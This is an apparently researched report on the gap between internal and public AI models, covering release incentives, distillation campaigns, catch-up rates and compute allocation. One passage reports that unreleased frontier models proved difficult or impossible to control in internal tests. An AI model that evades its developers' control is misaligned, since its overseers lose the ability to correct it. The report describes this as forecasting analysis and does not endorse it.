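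These cases also do not show that the gap, measured in months, has grown. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. In August 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reported that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their developers before release. But capability now rises faster, so 105 days at the recent rate corresponds to 4 ECI points, compared with 3 points for six months at the older rate.

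The access post predicts that the delay itself will lengthen, mainly because governments will have a larger say in releases and tend to move slowly, but also because stronger models will need more checks and safeguards. It predicts that factors that shorten the delay, including the need for revenue and the use of AI to speed up testing, will have a weaker effect.

Even a constant delay could matter more if AI starts to accelerate its own development. The post illustrates this with the AI Futures model, a mathematical forecast of AI progress. It forecasts that in June 2028 the best internal AI will speed up software research by a factor of 2.8, and a model three months older by a factor of about 2. By May 2029 the factors are 1,700 and 84. The lag stays at three months, but insiders' advantage grows from 1.4-fold to 20-fold. These numbers depend on the forecast of explosive progress, and according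 to the post they probably overstate the gap, because outsiders would often do work that AI speeds up less.

### Reasons to release and reasons to hold back

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked what companies would do with models able to contribute to frontier AI research. Half of these expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

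These proportions do not represent the whole field. The team invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. The reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages:

| Expected effect | Reason | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer gap | A released model would help competitors | 12 |
| Longer gap | Chips that serve customers cannot do research | 10 |
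| Longer gap | Others could misuse or copy the model | 6 |
| Shorter gap | Companies need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Shorter gap | Governments may stop companies from hoarding capability | 7 |

The argument about chips is that a company may gain more by using them for its own research than by selling their use to customers. One participant estimated that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case the company would be worse off selling the same computing for $200,000. The argument weakens if the company can use revenue from customers to buy more chips, and it fails if something other than labour limits research, such as a shortage of chips for experiments.

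Competition can encourage a company to withhold a model or to release it. A company that alone has a strong model may gain by withholding it, because rivals could use the model for their own research or train on its outputs. Once a rival sells an equally good model, the company gains little protection from secrecy and loses customers. A startup founder in the study thought that people overestimate how likely companies are to keep models secret, because AI companies must keep raising money and so must show investors growing revenue. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic under this pressure in September 2026, when they were preparing to go public while trying to reassure governments about risk.

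A commenter on the access post raised a similar objection, asking how companies could keep revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. Another commenter replied that companies could keep refining and distilling the models they already sell. The post's author added that existing models could spread to more customers, and that private demonstrations could persuade investors. The author put the chance that the Mythos generation would be the last on general sale at "maybe 10%".

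The need for revenue is a strong reason to expect public models to keep improving, but a weaker reason to expect companies to release their best ones. A company can sell a distilled or restricted model as long as it beats what rivals offer. One of the interviewed researchers predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. The best public models could then improve every few months while falling further behind the best internal ones.

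Recent reporting suggests that safety has become a stronger reason to hold models back. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

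An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even if doing so has drawbacks. Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is too vague to convert into months or ECI points. The report is still evidence that the gap was wide in November, because it agrees with what the companies had published. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts came from an unreleased model, and Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. However, OpenAI released Astra within a month of warning about its hacking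 abilities, so a serious danger does not always delay a release for long.

Mills also describes a compromise under discussion, in which companies would keep their strongest models private and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A customer might receive a proof from a company's strongest model without being able to give the model any other task. Anyone forecasting public access would have to specify whether that counts as access.

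## Why other developers and cheaper hardware catch up

Keeping a model private does not stop other developers from training one as good. Reaching any given level of capability costs less every year because chips get cheaper and training methods improve.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the standard model of this process. A developer who spends an amount i on training can buy f_h(i) arithmetic operations, which produce an AI model with performance f_a(f_h(i)). Cheaper chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. Together, these changes cut the cost of training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

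As efficiency rises, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford to reach it. Pilz et al. call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys a better model, so every developer improves, including the richest. They call this the performance effect.

Suppose a large company, a small company and an individual all want a model that can do a particular task, and none of them can afford to train one. After one round of improvements, the large company can. After another, the small company can too, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large company's newer models can do things that nobody else's can. New abilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first at the developer with the largest budget and reach the others later.

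There are exceptions. A narrow scientific model can be dangerous even if it takes little computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3. The largest developer may also fail to notice something its model can do, and outsiders could discover it first. And performance on some tasks can't improve much further. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer gives an advantage and everyone else can catch up completely.

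### How long a smaller budget takes

The model becomes a forecast once it has numbers. Suppose the leader trains a model with R times as much computation as a follower can afford. If the computation needed to reach that level falls by a factor of g each year, and the follower's budget of operations grows by a factor of h each year, the follower reaches the level after

t = ln R / ln(g × h) years.

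Ho and colleagues put g at about 6. A follower whose computing budget stays at a tenth of the leader's original budget then needs ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months, to catch up. Budgets usually grow, though. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. A follower whose budget grows at this rate needs ln 10 / ln(6 × 4) years, or about 9 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives fivefold growth instead, which shortens the wait to about 8 months.

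Cheaper chips contribute much less than better methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. A follower whose budget is fixed in dollars rather than operations therefore needs 13 or 14 months instead of 15. The fourfold growth is measured in operations, so it already includes this saving, and multiplying it by 1.3 would count the saving twice.

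If a follower's budget does not grow and the leader's does, the follower falls steadily further behind. With the same numbers, the time it needs to match the leader's latest model grows from 15 months today to almost 25 months a year from now.

The measured lag of open-weight models is about four months. With g × h = 24, the formula implies that a developer with that lag has about a third of the leader's budget. Many followers have much less. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The lag may be this short partly because individual training runs differ less than total budgets do, since developers spend most of their computing on experiments.

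DeepSeek-R1 is an even stronger example. Epoch estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against a "speculative guesstimate" of ten times as many for OpenAI's o1. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold reduction in compute should take 15 months, but R1 came out only 130 days after the preview version of o1. Epoch thinks the step to reasoning models improved efficiency much more than most innovations, so this comparison may be unusual. DeepSeek may also have benefited from OpenAI's models.

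Followers don't learn about every improvement immediately, and they sometimes benefit from other developers' models, but the formula accounts for neither. Of the several ways to catch up that it leaves out, distillation has the most evidence.

### Distillation

Training a strong model from scratch takes a lot of expensive trial and error. Another developer can skip part of it by asking the finished model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Large developers also do this with their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

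Epoch AI found only patchy evidence of how much computation distillation saves. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models cut the computation needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but by multiple orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, although distillation was only one of the techniques its developers used. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computation severalfold but doesn't close it.

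If distillation saves a factor of three, the low end of that guess, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget behaves like one with three tenths, and its lag falls from nearly 9 months to 4.5. Distillation could explain most of the difference between the formula's prediction and the measured lag. But the agreement is not strong evidence, since a factor of two or five would fit Epoch's guess equally well.

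Distillation saves less if the student model is too small. R1 scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters score 62%, 49% and 34%. On the mathematics test, the 7-billion model scores less than five points below R1. A distilled model can therefore nearly match its teacher on one test and do much worse on another.

American companies have published figures for how much their rivals have distilled, but not for how much it helped. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), from the American think tank SCSP, adds 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. SCSP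 cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts.

The totals combine very different amounts from different companies. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges in the first disclosure and DeepSeek for only 150,000. DeepSeek's share was too small to have had more than a negligible effect on its next model, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Interconnects, a newsletter about open models. The newsletter estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could improve a model meaningfully. Olmo 3's developers, by comparison, used 20 billion tokens of example answers in one stage of its training. Interconnects still doubts that distillation is a crucial factor or that its effect on the lag will be easy to measure.

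American security agencies disagree. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies and describes their development times as "significantly shorter" as a result, a phrase too vague to convert into months. Some of the advisory's claims are also hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1 came out. They also state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before K3's launch on 16 July, so its answers could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

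The case against the agencies' view rests on how developers now train reasoning models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts at problems a computer can check. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute at that stage. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate. This worked, though it was less efficient and the model's output was slightly odd. The post adds that Chinese companies could pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do, but distill because it is cheaper.

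These positions differ less than they seem to, because distillation can save a lot of computation early in training while reinforcement learning produces most of the final ability. If so, cutting off access would slow followers and raise their costs without stopping them. Benchmark scores cannot show how much it would slow them, because, as SCSP acknowledges, they do not separate a company's own progress from what it gained by distillation. In SCSP's chart, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 3 ECI points in January 2025 and about 9 in November. The alleged distillation campaigns were under way during this period, so distillation did not keep the gap from growing, but the gap might have grown more without it. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data and compare the computation needed.

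It is also unclear whether a distilled model can overtake its teacher. A White House memorandum of April 2026 says that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this used to be true but no longer always is, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well.

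### Published methods, staff and theft

A follower can copy a method without copying any outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. Sometimes the announcement itself is the most useful information, because other developers learn from it that the idea works.

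Epoch assumes that a follower copying a new model needs about three months for the training run, even if it understands the method on the day of the leader's release. A follower that catches up in four months would have only one month to work out the method, so it probably started earlier, based on its own research or rumours. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying were enough.

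Leading developers can also copy from those behind them. The leaders now publish little. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Makers of open-weight models often publish their methods, which the leaders can use. Epoch doubts that copying comes close to offsetting a tenfold difference in computing, but neither Epoch nor Pilz and his co-authors quantify the effect.

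Much of what companies no longer publish spreads when employees change jobs. Pilz and colleagues believe this is now the main way that improvements in efficiency spread. Pay will probably draw more employees to the leading companies than away from them. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. One well-informed recruit could still save a trailing company months of failed experiments, but there is no good estimate of how often this happens.

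Theft can remove the lag in one step. Someone who steals a model's weights immediately gets its full capability without training anything, and can take a model that the developer never released. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and large terrorist groups as possible thieves. They do not estimate how likely a theft is, and records of known cases would miss any that nobody detected. A forecaster should treat theft as a yearly probability that one particular group jumps to the internal frontier, because including it in an average lag would hide the risk.

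### The dispute over the rate

The least certain number in the formula is g, the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given level. Ho and colleagues assume that capability depends on training computation F as

C = k × ln F + b,

where k measures how much a model gains from more computation and b measures the quality of its methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of one generation differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed C fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

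The result depends on which Llama models are used to estimate k. The second generation alone gives a fourfold improvement a year, the third gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate what a final training run achieves. Followers can distill, so the estimate may be too low for this purpose.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, measures catching up more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the post tracks the least computation anyone had used to reach it, then fits a line to the decline over time. The computation needed fell about sixtyfold a year on a weighted average over the levels, and sixteenfold a year at the median level. The author expected a fall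 of about twentyfold over the following year.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of Ho's paper, replied that this method overestimates catch-up progress, but agreed that the older estimate of threefold a year is too low. Recent models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also get part of their score from extra computation at inference, which a count of training operations leaves out. The method is also fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that lines drawn through a handful of models have sometimes implied improvements of 30,000-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold.

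The table shows what each rate implies for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Lag if the follower's budget is fixed | Lag if it grows fourfold a year | Growing budget that fits a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (older estimate, initial training only) | 25 months | 11 months | 44% of the leader's |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months | 9 months | 35% |
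| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 12 months | 7 months | 29% |
| 20× (MIRI, expectation) | 9 months | 6 months | 23% |
| 60× (MIRI, weighted average) | 7 months | 5 months | 16% |

The rates differ by a factor of twenty, but the lags in the third column differ only by a factor of about two, because the lag depends on the logarithm of the rate. A forecaster can therefore say that a growing follower with a tenth of the budget should be roughly five to eleven months behind without knowing which rate is right. It would be wrong to use MIRI's sixtyfold rate and then shorten the lag again for distillation, because MIRI included distilled models in its estimate.

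### From the data centre to a gaming card

Most people who use AI need only enough computing power to run a model, not to train one, so a capability can reach them long before they could afford to recreate it. A large developer can speed this up by spending more on training to make a model that is cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference computation tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. The developer does this training once, and everyone who downloads the model benefits.

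This is how frontier performance can reach a single gaming GPU within 6 to 12 months, the lag Epoch AI measured in August 2025. In July 2025, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 75% o1 had scored seven months earlier. Epoch warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because makers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

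The lag may also have grown since then. On the ECI, a broader measure, the home model Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scores about two points below OpenAI's o3, a frontier model from a year earlier. That difference is within the uncertainty of the scores, but it is hard to reconcile with a lag of only six months.

People who pay for a service get the same capability at a lower price, rather than on a smaller chip. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks on different models between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today will cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two years.

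Earlier research found that prices fell much faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but it compared prices per token. A reasoning model may cost less per token and still cost more per answer, because it produces many more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used. They had only 21 price points for the software engineering benchmark, so their estimate for it is very uncertain and is compatible with no fall at all.

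On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. An ability that is expensive when it first appears may therefore become affordable quickly, while simple abilities that are already cheap get cheaper slowly.

Better methods explain only part of the fall in price. To remove the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which many companies compete to run, and then adjusted for falling hardware prices. That left a fall of about threefold a year from better methods. The rest came from cheaper chips and stronger competition, and price cuts driven by competition may not last. Meanwhile, the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose because users moved to larger models that reason for longer.

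### Where the model breaks down

A task can need so much inference that a follower might train an equally good model and still be unable to afford the same result. Some models cost thousands of dollars for one run through the software engineering benchmark, and OpenAI reportedly spent $3,000 running the model that achieved its breakthrough on the ARC-AGI puzzles. This barrier is temporary if prices keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which would reduce the $3,000 to between $300 and $600 after one year. It lasts longer for tasks that need thousands of copies of a model working at once.

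The formula also applies efficiency gains to every developer. Epoch AI suspects that most of these gains come from better training data, which a company can keep to itself. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A follower that can't afford this gets less than the full sixfold yearly improvement, though it may recover some or all of the data's benefit by distilling the finished model.

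Some improvements also help large developers more. Epoch describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Nobody has tested whether the advantage keeps growing up to the scale of current models. If it does, a follower with a tenth of the computing gets less out of the same published method, and the true lag is longer than the formula gives.

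Distillation requires access to the stronger model. Followers cannot query a model that is used only inside the company that developed it, so a longer release gap delays distillation by the same amount. Developers can also hinder distillation by hiding a model's reasoning, selling access only to vetted customers or, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers. According to Interconnects, stopping distillation completely is almost impossible while the best models are on general sale, and restricting chips would have far more impact.

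Export controls on chips reduce h, the growth of the follower's computing budget. Suppose the leader's budget grows fourfold a year and controls hold the follower's growth to twofold. A follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget is 11 months behind at first, and the lag grows by more than three months every year. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the two or three years from April 2026, because of the controls and because China cannot expand its own chip production quickly. Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres weaken the controls' effect, and the outlook beyond that period is much less certain.

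For open-weight models to catch up, a developer that can train a strong model must also be willing to release its weights. Companies have changed their minds in both directions. Baidu started publishing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1. By April 2026, however, Alibaba was showing signs of keeping more of its models closed, and Meta had wavered over whether to release the weights of its next generation. If the few companies near the frontier stopped publishing weights, the best open-weight model would fall further behind every month, even if those companies kept up with the leader.

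## Who holds the computing power and how many copies it can run

A developer that catches up with the leader still needs chips to run its model. A copy here means one running session of a model, and many sessions can share a single set of weights. Two companies with equally capable models can have very different effects if one has enough chips to run ten thousand copies and the other has enough to run ten million.

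A forecast that gives only a capability level leaves out how many copies of the model will run, for how long and for whom. Suppose a model needs an hour to check a program for security flaws. One copy running around the clock checks 168 programs a week, and a hundred thousand copies check almost 17 million. The effect on software security depends on whether those copies work for the software's maintainers or for attackers.

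Running more copies of a model does not always increase ability. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) will achieve dramatically more by working in parallel. A thousand copies can check a thousand programs, but they may all fail at a problem that one copy cannot solve.

### Shares of the world's computing power

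Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit (low-precision) operations per second (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Buyers need time to install chips, so only about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, or about 12 million if it was six.

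OpenAI's share is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later. Epoch AI estimated that, given the mix of Nvidia chips on sale each year, this power could run 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% to 15% of the operating total. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the figure against OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, which at typical rental prices gives 1.6 million.

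In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave estimates for the five developers that probably had the most computing power at the end of 2025. The last column below assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
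| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The medians add up to 38%, which agrees with Epoch's conclusion in May that the five together used less than half.

Google's figure is partly guesswork because its AI division, Google DeepMind, shares chips with the rest of the company. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than anyone else. Its finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning capacity goes to the cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch assumes DeepMind uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, but the true share could plausibly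 be anywhere from 32% to 67%.

Meta also needs chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements on its social networks. Epoch estimates that this leaves between a third and about four fifths of the total for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Anthropic's figure is based largely on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's power capacity. OpenAI's figure leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft customers, which could raise it by as much as a quarter.

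The five developers probably used under half of the chips, but a longer installation delay would raise their share. With a delay of six months, Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running, so the five would have used about 5.6 million of 12 million, or 47%. If DeepMind also used two thirds of Google's chips, their share would exceed half.

The world's other chips ran recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific models and smaller developers' language models, including open-weight ones. Computing power is more concentrated by country than by company. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

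### How fast the leaders' share is growing

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the operating total at the end of 2025. To illustrate where this could lead, Epoch supposes that two companies with a 20% share grow their computing power fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Their share after t years is

share(t) = 20% × (4 / 3)ᵗ.

It doubles to 40% after ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years, which Epoch rounds to 2.5, and reaches 80% after just under five years.

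More recent data suggest different growth rates, with spending on computing growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI (You, November 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, which is close to the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend in 2026. One of Anthropic's new suppliers is SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI and is renting out its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

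Growth in the world total may also be slowing. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total will eventually slow to match it. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, two companies growing fourfold a year would double their share in a year and a half, while two growing threefold would need almost four years.

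Everyone else can gain computing power even as the leaders' share rises. In Epoch's illustration, the rest of the world's share falls from 80% to 60% over 2.4 years, but the total grows about fourteenfold, so everyone else would still have more than ten times as much computing power as at the start.

The leaders' computing power cannot grow faster than the world's indefinitely, because once they use most of the chips, their growth depends on total production. Epoch calculates that fourfold growth would then require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Otherwise the leaders' computing power will grow more slowly, although better methods could still improve their models.

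### From chips to copies

The number of copies a set of chips can run is roughly

copies = (chips × useful operations per chip per second) / (operations per token × tokens per second per copy).

A model needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses to produce a token. A model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token therefore uses about 100 billion parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, uses 32 billion of its one trillion.

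The H100's peak is almost 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it delivers a tenth of that, 2 × 10¹⁴, as useful work, and each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, it can produce 1,000 tokens a second. That is enough for 20 copies that each produce 50 tokens a second. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could then run 34 million copies, if OpenAI used them for nothing else.

These numbers are illustrative upper limits, because the formula counts only the basic arithmetic for the tokens the model writes. The model must also process its input. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output in ordinary use, so the chips process nine tokens for each one the user gets back. As a conversation gets longer, each new token also needs more arithmetic to relate it to the earlier text.

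Memory is often a tighter limit than arithmetic. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips takes almost a thousandth of a second to do this, whether it is serving one user or several hundred, so providers serve many users with each read. But the chips also have to store and read working data for each user's text, and long texts require much more of it. Communication between chips also causes delays, and some chips sit idle when demand is low.

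Epoch's detailed model of Kimi K2.6 shows how well the simple formula works. A GB200 rack has the peak capacity of about 182 H100s, and at a tenth of that peak the formula gives 570,000 tokens a second. Epoch's model, calibrated against 111 test runs on real hardware, gives about 400,000 tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input. The simple formula is only moderately too high here because using a tenth of the peak already allows for large losses.

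It is far too high for long requests. The table gives Epoch's estimates for all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, and converts them into the number of copies that could run at 50 tokens a second.

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second | Copies of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (general use) | 20 billion | 400 million |
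| 25,000 (typical coding agent) | 6 billion | 120 million |
| 128,000 (long agent session) | 500 million | 10 million |

The same chips can run forty times as many copies on short requests as on long ones. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Epoch treated every request as new. An agent processes much of the same text at every step, and a provider can save the results. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a coding benchmark in which the chips can reuse over 95% of these saved results.

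Capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power. Inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). This is probably because newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduces an index that includes both memory and communication. A forecaster who projects the number of copies from H100-equivalents alone would therefore underestimate its growth.

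*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers can make with the memory they are likely to receive from 2025 through 2027. The estimate is tens to hundreds of millions of agents for today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion for the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because agents can work nights and weekends, the 1.9 billion could work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees. This comparison does not account for the quality of the work.

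### Research, internal use and customers

A developer divides its chips among creating new models, using models for its own work and serving customers. In Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a podcast transcript, Anthropic's finance chief describes these three uses and says the company can use its different chips interchangeably across them. The division can therefore change without new chips.

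The number of copies a developer can run matters a great deal for the internal frontier. A developer that sets aside 5% of its million H100-equivalents for internal use could run up to a million copies of the model in the example above.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported part of how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company chose computing as a measure partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs, which could help if developers agree to slow down (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). From 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of research computing and research driven by AI used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

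Both are percentages of the research budget for a single week, not of all Anthropic's computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third went to serving customers. If research also took two thirds of the total in July, AI-driven research used about 8% of all the company's computing.

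OpenAI devotes a larger share of its computing to customers. Epoch estimates that research and inference each took about half of it in 2025. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* cites an Epoch estimate that inference took about a quarter of spending in 2024. OpenAI's total cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion between those years, so spending on inference grew almost fivefold and spending on research grew about 60%.

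Neither company's inference figure separates all internal use from service to customers. Internal use appears to be growing very fast. An October summary in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. At that rate, even a small share of the company's computing would become a large one within a year.

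Companies have reasons to limit the share of their computing power that goes to customers. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that a developer spending most of its computing on inference would in effect be admitting that better models are no longer worth the investment. But serving customers helps pay for the chips. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that computing costs rose to 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter.

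### Why a shortage favours smaller models

The same chips can run about ten times as many copies of a model that needs a tenth as many operations per token. A company with too few chips to run its larger model for every user can therefore keep serving everyone by giving most of them a smaller one.

OpenAI has around a billion users. Half of its computing power at the end of 2025 could run at most 17 million copies of the example model, or one for every 57 users. With a model a tenth the size, it could run at most one copy for every six users. A company doesn't need a copy for each user, because most ask a short question and leave, but an agent can occupy a copy for hours.

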